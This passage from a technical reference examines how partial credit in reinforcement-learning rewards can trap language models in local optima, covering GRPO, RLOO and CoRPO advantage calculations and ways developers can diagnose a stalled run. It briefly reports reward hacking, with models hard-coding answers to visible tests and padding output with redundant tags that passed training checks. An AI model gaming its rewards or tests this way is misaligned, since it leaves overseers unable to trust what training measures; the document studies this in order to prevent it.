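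The paper's simulations are more informative about ordinary probabilities. In them, a policy chooses among five outputs. The best earns 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8, and the other three earn −1. The mediocre output starts at 50% and the best one at 5%, 10% or 15%. The policy first concentrates on the mediocre output and stagnates there, and it stagnates longer when the best output starts at a lower probability. If the mediocre output earns −1 instead of 0.8, the policy moves directly to the best one. Updates based on samples instead of exact gradients give similar results.

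At a starting probability of 5%, the average reward is zero. The best output's logit therefore grows at 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and the mediocre one's at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the best output loses probability from the first update. At 15%, the probability it gains from its own logit's growth is at first almost equal to the probability it loses to other outputs. All of these starting points are far outside the theorem's assumptions, so stalling doesn't require the extreme probabilities in the proof.

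In the theorem's setting, rewards initially vary more with partial credit than without it, so measuring their variation at the start of training would not reveal the problem. The variation collapses later, once the policy has concentrated on the mediocre output. Earlier research found that policy gradient is slow when nearly all outputs earn the same reward, but a developer who therefore picked the reward with more initial variation would pick the slower one.

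### When practice at partial solutions helps

So far, each output had its own logit, which an update could change without affecting any other. In a language model, outputs share parameters. Shang and colleagues represent this by giving each output a feature vector φ, a list of numbers that describes it. The logit of an output y then changes at the rate

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,A(z)\,\langle \phi(z), \phi(y)\rangle,$$

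where the angle brackets denote the inner product. It is positive if two outputs have similar features and negative if their features point in opposing directions.

If the best and the mediocre outputs are similar, training on the mediocre one also raises the best one's logit as long as the mediocre one earns more than average. Shang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the feature vectors, partial credit then doesn't cause the long stall. If the outputs are similar enough, partial credit can even be necessary, because without it training lowers the logits of both outputs and the policy never gets close to the maximum reward.

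If the features of the mediocre and best outputs oppose each other, reinforcing the mediocre output directly lowers the best output's logit. The proven minimum delay then grows faster as π₀ shrinks, and for some starting policies, training never raises the reward above that of the mediocre output. This happens even with exact gradients and unlimited time, although some parameter settings would make the best output arbitrarily likely.

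The paper illustrates this by keeping the same five rewards and starting probabilities and changing only how similar the best output is to the mediocre one. The policy stalled when the two outputs had unrelated features, stalled for longer when their features were opposed, and went on to the best output when their features were similar.

In the example with the grid of products, the easy and the efficient program both have to read the grid and return an answer of the right shape, so practice at one may help with the other. But the model has to choose between their ways of computing the products, so reinforcing one makes the other rarer. We can't tell from the credit alone which effect is stronger.

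### An experiment with two writing constraints

Shang and colleagues also tested partial credit on real language models. They took 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and added the same two constraints to each. The constraints, such as "the response must start with a verb", came from IFBench, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with GRPO and no KL penalty. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each satisfied constraint, and the other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise.

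When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while with the binary reward it could learn both. When it initially satisfied both about equally often, either reward tended to work well. Two other small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, gave similar results.

The failures with partial credit look like genuine local optima. A model that satisfies only the easier constraint earns 0.5, whether it ignores the harder one or tries for it and misses. The break-even probability for trying is therefore zero. The binary runs show that the model could learn both constraints. If it satisfied both in most of its outputs, it would have averaged more than 0.5 under the partial-credit reward too. Training with partial credit thus failed to reach a higher-reward policy that the same model could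 learn.

The reason training failed is less clear. If a model could adjust its success on each constraint separately, training would always push it somewhat towards satisfying the harder one, since doing so always adds 0.5 to the reward. Partial credit would then slow learning somewhat but not reverse it. More likely, outputs that satisfy only the easier constraint crowd out those that satisfy both, as in the theory. GRPO's rescaling of rewards may also contribute.

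The appendix reports exceptions: for some pairs of constraints, the model learned both quickly with partial credit, although it initially satisfied one far more often than the other. The binary reward sometimes worked for these pairs too, but it was more likely to fail when the model almost never satisfied both constraints at the start. So a large difference in difficulty is a warning sign, but it isn't enough to predict which reward will work better.

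We can't tell from these experiments how often partial credit causes stalling. Shang and colleagues tried several pairs of constraints per model and reported those that showed representative behavior. All three models are small, and each run trained on a single pair of constraints, while developers normally mix many kinds of tasks.

The paper applies the same reasoning to reward models. Standard ranking accuracy counts every wrong ordering as equally bad. Shang and colleagues tested a variant that ignores a wrong ordering if all the worse outputs score below the language model's current average, because such outputs are unlikely to gain probability. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and checked which measure better predicted how much the language models improved. The variant usually did better than standard accuracy, but its correlation with improvement stayed below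 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accounting for which outputs are likely to gain probability evidently helps, but it leaves most of the differences between reward models unexplained.

### A model with two parameters

The theory above treats each full solution as an output that the model either writes or doesn't, and leaves out that attempts can get better with practice. The simple model below adds this improvement. It is this reference's own calculation and doesn't come from a published source.

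The policy attempts a full solution with probability a and settles otherwise. Attempts succeed with probability p. Both probabilities are sigmoids of one parameter each, a = σ(u) and p = σ(v), so they stay strictly between 0 and 1. As before, settling earns s and a failed attempt earns b. The expected reward is

$$J = a\,[\,p + (1-p)\,b\,] + (1-a)\,s.$$

If training follows the exact gradient of J, the two parameters change at the rates

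$$\frac{du}{dt} = a(1-a)(1-b)(p-p^*), \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = a(1-b)\,p(1-p),$$

where p* is the break-even probability. The right-hand equation is always positive, so attempts keep getting better, but only in proportion to how often the model makes them. The left-hand equation is negative while p is below p*, so attempts become rarer until they succeed often enough to pay. The outcome depends on whether p rises above p* before a becomes tiny.

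Since p can approach 1 in this model, any settling at s below 1 comes from training and not from the reward.

Dividing one equation by the other eliminates time and gives an equation that can be solved exactly. Along every training path,

$$\ln\frac{a}{1-a} + \frac{1}{1-a} - G(p) = \text{constant}, \qquad G(p) = (1-2p^*)\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1-p^*}{1-p} + \frac{p^*}{p}.$$

The share of attempts is lowest when p reaches p*. Substituting p* and the starting point gives this minimum. The table shows the results for b = 0.2 and a policy that starts by attempting half the time. The last column comes from integrating the equations numerically, where one unit of time corresponds to one update with a learning rate of 1.

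| Settling pays | p* | p0 | Lowest share of attempts | Time until attempts succeed 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.05 | about 50% | about 80 |
| s = 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.01 | about 7% | about 1,000 |
| s = 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.05 | about 1% | about 1,500 |
| s = 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.01 | about 10⁻¹⁵ | about 10¹⁶ |

With s = 0.5 and p0 = 0.05, the rate at which the model attempts full solutions falls from 50% to 1% and then recovers. It takes roughly 800 units of time to reach the low point and almost 700 more to return to 50%, by which time about 90% of attempts succeed. Near the low point, the model has almost stopped attempting full solutions, although the exact gradient would eventually bring the rate back up.

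With p0 = 0.01, attempts practically disappear. Lowering their initial success rate p0 from 0.05 to 0.01 reduces their minimum share by a factor of about seven trillion because of the term p*/p in G. When p0 is small, this term dominates, and the minimum share shrinks roughly like exp(−p*/p0). Here the ratio p*/p0 rises from 7.5 to 37.5.

Halving the credit for settling to 0.25 cuts p* from 0.375 to 0.0625, because the fallback credit of 0.2 is now 80% of the credit for settling. A model starting at p0 = 0.05 is then only slightly below p*, and its share of attempts barely falls before it starts to rise. With a binary reward (s = b = 0), the share of attempts never declines, and the model reaches 90% success after about 60 units of time from p0 = 0.05 and about 200 from p0 = 0.01.

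A policy does worse if it rarely attempts full solutions at the start. For s = 0.5 and p0 = 0.05, the minimum is 1% when a starts at 0.5, but 0.004% when a starts at 0.01.

The precise figures matter less than how sharply they change, because the model leaves out much of a real run. A language model also learns from other problems, which could raise p above p* without any attempts at this one and would make the trap shallower. But learning to settle for partial credit on many easy-to-game problems could also lower a on this one. The exact gradient is also an idealization that favors the binary reward, because it includes even the rarest successes.

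### In what sense this is a local optimum

In the two-parameter model, a policy that settles completely (a = 0) is a local optimum if p is below p*. Increasing a slightly would lower the expected reward, and increasing p slightly would leave it unchanged because the policy makes no attempts. No small change therefore increases the reward, even though a policy with a and p close to 1 would earn almost 1.

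But a sigmoid never reaches exactly 0. As long as a is positive, the exact gradient still improves attempts a little, p eventually passes p*, and the policy leaves the trap. More generally, exact softmax policy gradient with a separate logit for each output always converges to the best policy, as Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) recount in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*. With a suitable learning rate, its expected reward after t updates is at most 5/(c²t) below the maximum, where c is the lowest probability of the best output during training.

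The guarantee weakens as c, the best output's lowest probability during training, gets smaller. If c is 0.001, the bound requires 50 million updates to ensure a reward within 0.1 of the maximum. Shang and colleagues' theorem implies that a mediocre output can push c arbitrarily low. If outputs share features in an unfavorable way, as in the case with opposing features, training is no longer certain to escape even eventually.

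Actual training estimates the gradient from a limited number of rollouts, so whether it reaches the best policy can depend on the update rule. For the plain softmax gradient, Mei and colleagues prove that the probability of falling short of the best policy still goes to zero over infinitely many updates, at least when rewards contain no noise. Natural policy gradient and normalized policy gradient converge much faster with exact gradients, but with sampled ones they can get stuck on a suboptimal output forever. The natural version accounts for how strongly each parameter affects the policy, and the normalized version divides the gradient by its length.

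Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed how this happens with natural gradients in *Beyond variance reduction*. In their example, three actions give rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the best one starts with a probability of about 0.6%. If the baseline is below 0.7, every time the policy samples the 0.7 action, the update makes that action more likely. The policy then samples it even more often and may never sample the best action again. Chung and colleagues call this *committal* behavior. Some of their 15 runs got stuck on the 0.7 action with a low baseline, and some did even with the baseline that minimizes the noise in the updates. All runs reached the best action when the baseline was the policy's expected reward or a higher value.

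Mei and colleagues generalized this into the *committal rate*, which measures how aggressively a method commits to the actions it happens to sample. They prove that methods with no outside information about which action is best face a trade-off. Either the method is certain to find the best policy but its shortfall shrinks no faster than 1/t, or it converges faster but has some chance of never finding that policy.

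Even a guarantee that holds over infinitely many updates means little for a finite run. Each of Shang and colleagues' Qwen runs sampled 96 rollouts for each of 16 prompts at each of 1,000 updates, or about 1.5 million rollouts in total. If 1% of these were attempts, as at the low point with s = 0.5 and p0 = 0.05, the run would contain about 15,000 attempts. At the low point with p0 = 0.01, the chance of at least one attempt in 1.5 million rollouts would be about two in a billion.

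## How group comparisons and sample counts change the effect of credit size

Many training programs rescale the rewards within each group of rollouts. A smaller partial credit therefore doesn't always mean a weaker push toward partial solutions. Li and colleagues give the formulas for two common methods, GRPO and *REINFORCE leave-one-out* (RLOO). Both sample G rollouts for a prompt and score them r₁ to r_G. Their advantages are

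$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma+\varepsilon}, \qquad A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i-\mu),$$

where μ is the group's mean reward, σ is its standard deviation and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The last expression for RLOO follows from rearranging the sum. For any given group, the two methods agree on which rollouts to make more likely, because both advantages have the sign of r_i − μ. They differ in size. RLOO multiplies by the same constant in every group (8/7 for groups of eight), while GRPO divides by a number that depends on the rewards in that group.

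### Groups without a full solution

Suppose that five of eight rollouts are partial solutions that earn a credit c and the other three earn nothing. The mean is 0.625c and the standard deviation is 0.484c. Under GRPO, c appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels:

| Credit | Partial output, RLOO | Zero output, RLOO | Partial output, GRPO | Zero output, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
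| 0.5 | 0.214 | −0.357 | 0.775 | −1.291 |
| 0.05 | 0.021 | −0.036 | 0.775 | −1.291 |

Cutting the credit from 0.5 to 0.05 makes this group's update ten times smaller under RLOO but leaves it unchanged under GRPO. GRPO cancels only a factor common to all the rewards, so when there are several levels of credit, raising one relative to the others still changes its update.

Even under RLOO, the optimizer can undo part of the reduction. Optimizers such as Adam divide each update by the size of recent gradients, so they largely cancel a uniform cut if no group contains a full solution. The cut still matters once some groups contain full solutions, because it reduces the weight of the other groups relative to them.

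*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tested the cancellation on agents built from small Qwen3 models. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the reward was 10 for success and 0 for failure. The agent also predicted features of its next observation, and each step added a reward of 0.1 times the change in prediction accuracy. These prediction rewards total at most 0.1 per episode, so even perfect prediction can't make up for a drop of more than one percentage point in the success rate.

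All eleven runs that kept the prediction reward and GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation collapsed. In ALFWorld, prediction accuracy rose toward 100% while success fell toward zero. Wang also tried multipliers of 0.01 and 0.03 instead of 0.1, but the advantages were about equally large at all three values, and success ended at 1% or less each time. Removing only the division brought success back to the level of agents trained without the prediction reward. Training could therefore reach a far better policy with the same reward, which makes the collapse a genuine local optimum.

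The setup made the effect unusually strong. The program pooled the steps of four rollouts, up to 200 values, before dividing by the standard deviation. One exceptional value can get an advantage of about 14 in a pool of 200, compared with 1.5 in a pool of four. Wang states that the cancellation requires the prediction reward to vary much more within the group than ε and any other reward component. Here the pool also included a penalty for invalid actions, and the prediction reward may not have varied much more than that penalty at every stage.

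Hu and colleagues accept that the multiplier cancels in failing groups but argue that this is safe for their progress score, because the score measures exact progress toward a known correct result. They graded 24 groups of eight rollouts on data-warehouse tasks. All 192 rollouts earned zero for completion, but the progress scores differed within every group. Their training runs don't test the argument, because those runs subtract a mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

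Variants of GRPO handle the division by the standard deviation differently. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), Dr. GRPO omits it and DAPO discards groups whose standard deviation is zero. If DAPO's filter uses the total reward, it would keep the group of five partial and three zero outputs, because those rewards differ. Wang left out groups in which every rollout failed, which only partly rescued the agents.

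### Groups with at least one full solution

Full solutions raise the group mean and can turn the advantage of partial solutions negative. Let a group contain F full solutions, M partial ones with credit c and Z outputs that earn nothing. The update reinforces the partial solutions if c exceeds the mean:

$$c > \frac{F+cM}{F+M+Z} \iff c\,(F+Z) > F \iff c > \frac{F}{F+Z}.$$

The number of partial solutions drops out. In a group with one full solution, five partial ones and two zeros, the threshold is 1/3. A credit of 0.5 is above it and a credit of 0.1 is below it:

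| Credit | Group mean | Output | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4375 | full | 0.643 | 1.877 |
| | | partial | 0.071 | 0.209 |
| | | zero | −0.500 | −1.460 |
| 0.1 | 0.1875 | full | 0.929 | 2.621 |
| | | partial | −0.100 | −0.282 |
| | | zero | −0.214 | −0.605 |

If the single full solution had earned nothing, the threshold would be zero, and the update would reinforce the five partial solutions at either credit. If the two samples that earned zero had been full solutions instead, the threshold would be 1, and the update would suppress the partial solutions at any credit below 1.

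The threshold is the break-even comparison applied to a single group. If the partial solutions come from settling and all other outputs are attempts, F/(F + Z) is the share of attempts in the group that succeeded. More generally, the update reinforces settling if s exceeds the average reward of the group's attempts, including any fallback credit. The comparison between the two strategies in each group is therefore based on a few attempts by the current policy.

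The formula assumes that every full solution gets a reward of 1. With multi-part rewards, full solutions can get different rewards, and *GDEPO* (2026) proves that a correct output can then have a negative advantage. Suppose a correct answer adds 0.5 to the reward, and qualities such as formatting and brevity add up to 1 in total. In a group of eight, the only correct output gets 0.1 for these qualities, for a reward of 0.6, while the seven wrong outputs get 0.9 each. The mean reward is 0.8625, so the correct output has a negative advantage and the update makes it less likely.

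### Dividing can shift the break-even probability

GRPO's division also changes how much weight different groups get, and this can reverse the average result. Take a model that rarely attempts a full solution, so that a typical group with an attempt has one attempt and seven settling outputs. In such a group, the attempt's GRPO advantage is

$$\pm\sqrt{G-1} = \pm 2.65 \quad \text{for } G=8,$$

with a plus if the attempt earns more than s and a minus if it earns less. The size of the difference doesn't matter. On average, GRPO therefore makes attempts more common only if they succeed more than half the time, whatever the credit, as long as failed attempts earn less than s.

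With s = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the break-even probability is 0.375. Attempts that succeed 45% of the time earn 0.56 on average, compared with 0.5 for settling. Under RLOO, their average advantage in these groups is 0.45 × 0.5 − 0.55 × 0.3 = 0.06, so they become more common. Under GRPO, it is (0.45 − 0.55) × 2.65 = −0.26, so they become rarer. Lowering the credit doesn't fix this. With s = 0.05 and b = 0, attempts earn more than settling on average if they succeed more than 5% of the time, but GRPO makes them more common only if they succeed more than 50% of the time. Conversely, with s = 0.8 and b = 0, attempts that succeed 60% of the time earn less than settling on average, but GRPO makes them more common.

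The requirement disappears if failed attempts earn exactly as much as settling. A failure then leaves all eight rewards equal and causes no update, while a success still gets an advantage of +2.65. The binary reward meets this condition because failed attempts and settling both earn nothing. Under GRPO, even a tiny credit for settling can therefore have a large effect if failed attempts don't earn it. The distortion is smaller in large groups with many attempts, because the standard deviation varies less from group to group.

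*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two rollouts per group, the division keeps only the sign of the reward difference. For larger groups, the paper calculates where training should settle under a reward with a diversity bonus. In groups of four, the predicted stable share of an answer was 0.875 without the division and 0.686 with it. A trained 9-billion-parameter model ended at 0.695. In this case, the division changed the policy that training settled on by a predictable amount.

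Forecasting provides a cleaner test, because *proper scoring rules* give the highest average score to a forecaster who reports the true probability. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, to forecast events, with and without the division. The division made the forecasts score progressively worse during training on both of the paper's scoring rules, and the model became overconfident. There was no significant difference in how often the top-ranked outcome was right. A simple case suggests why the model became overconfident. For an event with a true probability of 70%, a forecast of 90% scores worse on average than a forecast of 70%, but it scores better whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. If every win counts the same, training favors the 90% forecast.

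Graded rewards cause a further problem when outputs are nearly equal, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out that groups with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 can get similar advantages, although the quality gap is ten times larger in the first. In a diagnostic comparison, training without this division improved faster and reached a higher peak. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates that with binary rewards and groups of eight, GRPO scales one group's rewards at most 1.51 times as much as another's. If the reward is instead the share of 40 people who named a recommended item, an item that one person named can get the same advantage as an item that all 40 named.

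The evidence doesn't show that developers should always drop GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, one run that used this division with graded rewards diverged after about 850 steps. Another model trained normally once the setup also controlled for length, and there the division helped with both binary and graded rewards. The division also gives rare successes more weight. With a binary reward, a lone success in a group of eight gets an advantage of 2.65 under GRPO, compared with 1 under RLOO.

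### How many rollouts it takes to see a success

No method can reinforce a full solution that never appears in a rollout. If q is the chance that a rollout is a full solution, a group of G rollouts contains none with probability (1 − q)^G. Here q is p0 times the share of rollouts that are attempts.

| q | Groups of eight without a full solution | Rollouts per full solution, on average | Rollouts for a 95% chance of at least one |
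|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 20 | 59 |
| 1% | 92% | 100 | 299 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 99.92% | 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 99.9992% | 1 million | about 3 million |

Larger groups help only moderately. At q = 5%, Hu and colleagues note, 44% of groups of 16 still contain no success.

A training run spreads its rollouts over many problems. Li and colleagues trained on 3,521 programming problems for 768 updates, with 64 problems per update and 16 rollouts for each. Over the whole run, each problem received about 223 rollouts on average. For a problem with q = 1%, the chance of at least one full solution would be 89% if q stayed constant. At q = 10⁻⁴ it would be 2.2%, and at 10⁻⁶ about 0.02%. At these lower values, the model is unlikely to solve the problem unless what it learns from other problems, or from partial credit, raises q.

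Meanwhile, the groups without a success keep reinforcing partial solutions. At q = 10⁻⁴, about 1,249 of 1,250 groups of eight contain no full solution. Suppose each of these has five partial solutions and three zeros, and the remaining group has a full solution in place of one zero. Adding up advantages gives a rough comparison. Under RLOO, the full solution's advantage equals the total advantage of the partial solutions in 0.6 failing groups if the credit is 0.5, and in 9 failing groups if it is 0.05. Under GRPO, the corresponding numbers of groups are about 0.5 and 0.7. For the full solution's advantage to match the total from all 1,249 failing groups, the credit would have to be below about 0.0004 under RLOO. Under GRPO, no positive credit would be small enough, unless it were so tiny that ε mattered.

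With a binary reward, many programs discard the groups without a success. The remaining groups make a hard problem look easier than it is. At a success rate of q = 5%, groups of eight that contain both successes and failures have an average success rate of about 15%. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that the estimate of the expected reward therefore tends to be too high on problems with a success rate below 50%, which makes the advantage of a correct answer too small. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias but doesn't remove it.

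### A baseline that keeps failures negative

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, object to GRPO's baseline because it can reinforce a failed output for being less bad than the rest of its group. Their alternative, Correctness-Relative Policy Optimization (CoRPO), never lets the baseline fall below the lowest reward that counts as correct:

$$\text{baseline} = \max(R_{\text{min correct}},\ \mu).$$

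While the group mean is below this threshold, every failed output gets a negative advantage. Once the mean is above it, the method is the same as GRPO, and correct outputs compete with each other.

Garg and colleagues tested this on a judging task. A model based on Qwen3-8B read a question with two candidate answers and rated each answer −2, −1, 1 or 2. The reward depended on how much higher the model rated the correct answer, so a mildly wrong verdict earned more than a confidently wrong one. In one example, a wrong verdict earned a reward of −1 in a group with a mean of −1.125. GRPO gave it an advantage of +0.125, which reinforced it. CoRPO, with a threshold of 0, gave it an advantage of −1. In a representative GRPO batch, 18% of the rollouts failed but still got a positive advantage.

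An early version of the paper compares GRPO with CoRPO and with a baseline fixed at the threshold. All models were trained on coding questions with one correct and one incorrect answer. Each score is the percentage of problems on which at least one of 16 samples gave the right verdict.

| Test | GRPO | Fixed threshold | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first answer correct | 87.1 | 80.2 | 83.2 |
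| Coding, second answer correct | 86.3 | 89.5 | 86.3 |
| Coding, both incorrect | 50.0 | 64.0 | 56.0 |
| Coding, both correct | 89.6 | 93.7 | 95.8 |
| Math, first answer correct | 79.3 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Math, second answer correct | 81.4 | 87.1 | 81.4 |

CoRPO did no better than GRPO on the kind of question used in training, but it matched or beat GRPO on the other four tests. CoRPO didn't clearly beat the simpler fixed threshold.

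A later version reports a similar pattern. On hard coding questions, GRPO fell from 87.0% midway through training to 81.7% at the end, while CoRPO rose from 75.6% to 80.9%. On hard math questions, which neither model had trained on, CoRPO finished at 81.2% and GRPO at 78.8%. The math test set had only 157 examples in total, so this difference amounts to at most four problems. The experiments also cover only one base model and a judging task, and provide little evidence about whether CoRPO would help a model write full solutions.

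CoRPO is meant for poorly calibrated rewards, but these make the threshold hard to choose. Garg and colleagues suggest basing it on the reward a well-calibrated grader would require for a correct answer and on the average reward for problems of medium difficulty. They also found that their method worked better with fewer levels of credit. Replacing a scale from 0 to 10 with the four ratings raised average accuracy on coding questions from 37% to 56%, although the share solved at least once in 16 samples fell from 85% to 83%.

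A partial solution can become more likely even when its advantage is negative. Suppose a model has a 5/8 chance of writing a partial solution, which earns 0.5, and a 3/8 chance of writing a worthless output, which earns 0. Suppose also that a group of eight samples contains five partial solutions and three worthless outputs. With a baseline of 1, the partial solutions have an advantage of −0.5 and the worthless outputs −1. The update pushes the worthless outputs down harder, so the partial solution gains probability. If each output has its own logit, this gain is the same as with the group mean as the baseline, where the partial solutions have an advantage of +0.1875.

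In policy gradient methods, a fixed baseline doesn't change the average update. CoRPO's baseline is fixed as long as the group mean stays below the threshold, so in that range it favors the same policies on average as the plain reward does. The baseline can still change individual runs. Experiments by Chung and colleagues suggest that a higher baseline might keep a model out of a genuine local optimum, but it can't correct partial credit that gives a model more reward for settling.

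## Finding out which case a training run is in

To diagnose a settled model, developers can score a known full solution and a settled output, measure how often attempts succeed now, estimate how often they could succeed after practice, and compare both rates with the break-even probability. They can then confirm the result with one more training run.

Waiting to see whether the model recovers is not a reliable way to tell the two cases apart, because a stall can last a very long time. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that this can happen even when the second-best response starts out only twice as likely as the best one.

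### Scoring known outputs

The developers first run the training reward, with all its penalties, on a full solution they know is correct and on a sample of settled outputs. The average reward for the settled outputs is s, and the full solution should earn about 1. If the full solution earns much less, the grader may be rejecting correct work, for instance because of a tight time limit, and the developers have to fix this before going on. For one of the two datasets that Li and colleagues used, the makers checked the tests by running reference solutions.

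If the grader works but penalties give the full solution a lower total reward than the output the model has settled on, the credit is misweighted even for a model that never fails at the full solution. The model could then earn more only by finding a full solution with smaller penalties, such as a shorter one.

The score has to come from the training reward itself, because evaluation scripts are often stricter. In *R²PO* (2026), the training reward checked only that certain formatting tags were present, while the evaluation script required each tag to appear exactly once. The model learned to write redundant reasoning blocks, which did not lower its training reward but failed the evaluation. Scoring these outputs with the evaluation script would have badly underestimated their training reward.

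A model may also settle in more than one way. Besides the reward for code that ran without errors, *Agnostics* tried a reward for passing only the tests shown in the prompt, and models hard-coded the answers to those tests. If there are several kinds of settled output, s should be the highest of their average rewards.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) recommends similar checks before any training. One is to see whether the reward ranks two drives the way people clearly would. Another is to find the level of risk at which the reward rates a gamble and a safe outcome equally, which is the same calculation as the break-even probability. Most of the reward functions they examined, from 19 publications, failed these checks. For the grid problem, with s = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the developers would ask whether they want the model to write the slow program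 whenever it is less than 75% sure of the efficient one.

### Getting the model to attempt full solutions

A settled model rarely attempts a full solution, so its ordinary rollouts contain too few attempts to measure. The developers can ask for attempts in the prompt, give a hint, or write the first lines of the solution for the model to continue. In the grid problem, they might forbid multiplying all the numbers together. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used prompts such as "always attempt an answer, even if you are unsure", although the model was also trained to follow such prompts.

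The share of attempts that succeed estimates p0, and the average reward of failed attempts estimates b. Outputs that ignore the prompt and settle anyway don't count as attempts. But a failed attempt still counts if the agent then submits a saved copy of the easy program.

Hints inflate the estimate of p0 by making the task easier. A request to try harder reveals nothing about the solution, but a prefix that contains the main idea may reveal most of it. The best prompt for estimating p0 is the weakest one that reliably produces attempts.

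The developers should also sample without any special prompt to see how often training encounters a success. If c of n sampled programs pass every test, Li and colleagues estimate the chance of at least one success in k samples as

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With one success in 16 samples, the estimated chance that a group of eight contains at least one success is 50%. Assuming a success rate of 1/16 would give 40%, and estimates made this way are too low on average.

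### What zero successes show

Suppose that none of n attempts succeeds. If the true success probability were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this probability is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded. Zero successes in 100 attempts are therefore compatible with a success rate of up to 3%, and zero in 1,000 with a rate of up to 0.3%.

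With small samples, the bound is often too loose to separate two models. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) compares models on 20 prompts each. The baseline passed no tests on any prompt, and a model trained with partial credit passed at least one test on one prompt. The paper presents this as a pilot but describes the result as consistent with partial credit helping a model reach its first successes. Zero out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%, and one out of 20 with anything from 0.1% to 25%, so the two models may be equally good.

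The n in the formula counts attempts, not rollouts. If a model attempts a full solution in 1% of its rollouts, 1,000 rollouts contain about ten attempts. If all of them fail, the upper bound on p0 is 26%, not the 0.3% that n = 1,000 would give.

The bound also applies only to the current model. *Agnostics* trained Qwen3-4B to write Fortran with a binary reward, which was zero for the first several updates. The untrained model solved only 0.09% of the training problems, so with 128 rollouts per update, roughly nine in ten updates would contain no success at first. Over the whole run, the model nevertheless produced 11,400 correct programs, while the untrained model produced 158 from the same number of samples. The model's score on a separate benchmark rose from 0% to 15%.

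### Estimating how good attempts could become

The attainable success probability p_max is the hardest number to estimate. The best evidence is another version of the same model that succeeds more often, such as a later checkpoint, a copy trained with a different reward, or a copy fine-tuned on full solutions. If such a version succeeds in 60% of its attempts, p_max is at least 60%. The developers should measure the success rate on problems left out of the fine-tuning, since a copy that has memorized solutions may fail on new problems.

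None of these methods gives an upper bound. In the Fortran run in *Agnostics*, the small model reached 15% on the benchmark through reinforcement learning. The same model reached only 3% when fine-tuned instead on 1,987 solutions written by a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking. The larger model itself scored 12%, so neither its score nor the fine-tuned model's was a limit on what the small model could reach.

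A larger model's success can also be misleading in the other direction, because the smaller model may be unable to copy it. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) studies learners that cannot follow through on an expert's moves and compares them with the best policy they can carry out. The estimate of p_max should likewise be limited to policies that the smaller model can carry out. The training that raised Qwen3-4B's score in Lua from 11% to 23% didn't improve two smaller models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

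Hinted runs provide weaker evidence. If the model usually succeeds once a hint names the right method, it can carry out the method and mainly needs to learn when to use it. If it fails even when given half the solution, p_max may be low, but more practice could still change this.

### Comparing the estimates with the break-even probability

For the grid problem, suppose that 4 of 40 prompted attempts succeed and that a fine-tuned copy succeeds in 176 of 200. The 95% interval is 4% to 23% for p0 and 83% to 92% for the copy. The break-even probability of 75% lies between the two intervals, so attempts earn less than the easy program now but could earn more. A model that stays with the easy program is therefore in a genuine local optimum.

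If the copy had succeeded in only 60% of its attempts, the result would have suggested misweighted credit, but the diagnosis would be less certain because a better-trained copy might still exceed 75%. Finding one policy that earns more than the settled one is enough to establish a local optimum, but the evidence for misweighting is always a failure to find such a policy. Jueng avoided this problem in the gridworld by computing the best policy exactly.

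Comparing average rewards is often simpler than using success probabilities. The developers run the settled model and the fine-tuned copy on the same problems and score both with the training reward, including any KL penalty relative to the original reference model. The averages also include outputs that are hard to classify as attempts or settling.

### Starting from a model that already solves the problems

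To confirm the diagnosis, developers can start a new training run with the same reward from a model that already solves the problems. If the partial credit is misweighted, the model should drift toward partial solutions. If the original run was in a local optimum, the model should keep solving the problems, because the reward favors full solutions once attempts succeed often enough.

When the estimates of s, b and p_max are right, the outcome of this test is predictable. The test is still worth running because the estimates may be wrong. The model may discover a partial solution that earns more reward than the ones the developers scored, or the training code may apply a penalty differently than they assumed.

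The starting model's success rate should be about as high as the best evidence for p_max suggests. If its success rate is below the break-even probability but could rise above it with more practice, the model may drift back to the original local optimum, which would look like misweighting.

The change in the average training reward helps to interpret the result:

| Full solutions | Average training reward | Likely cause of the original settling |
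|---|---|---|
| become rarer | rises | misweighted partial credit |
| become rarer | falls | unclear, since training itself is doing damage |
| stay common | stays above what settling pays | genuine local optimum |

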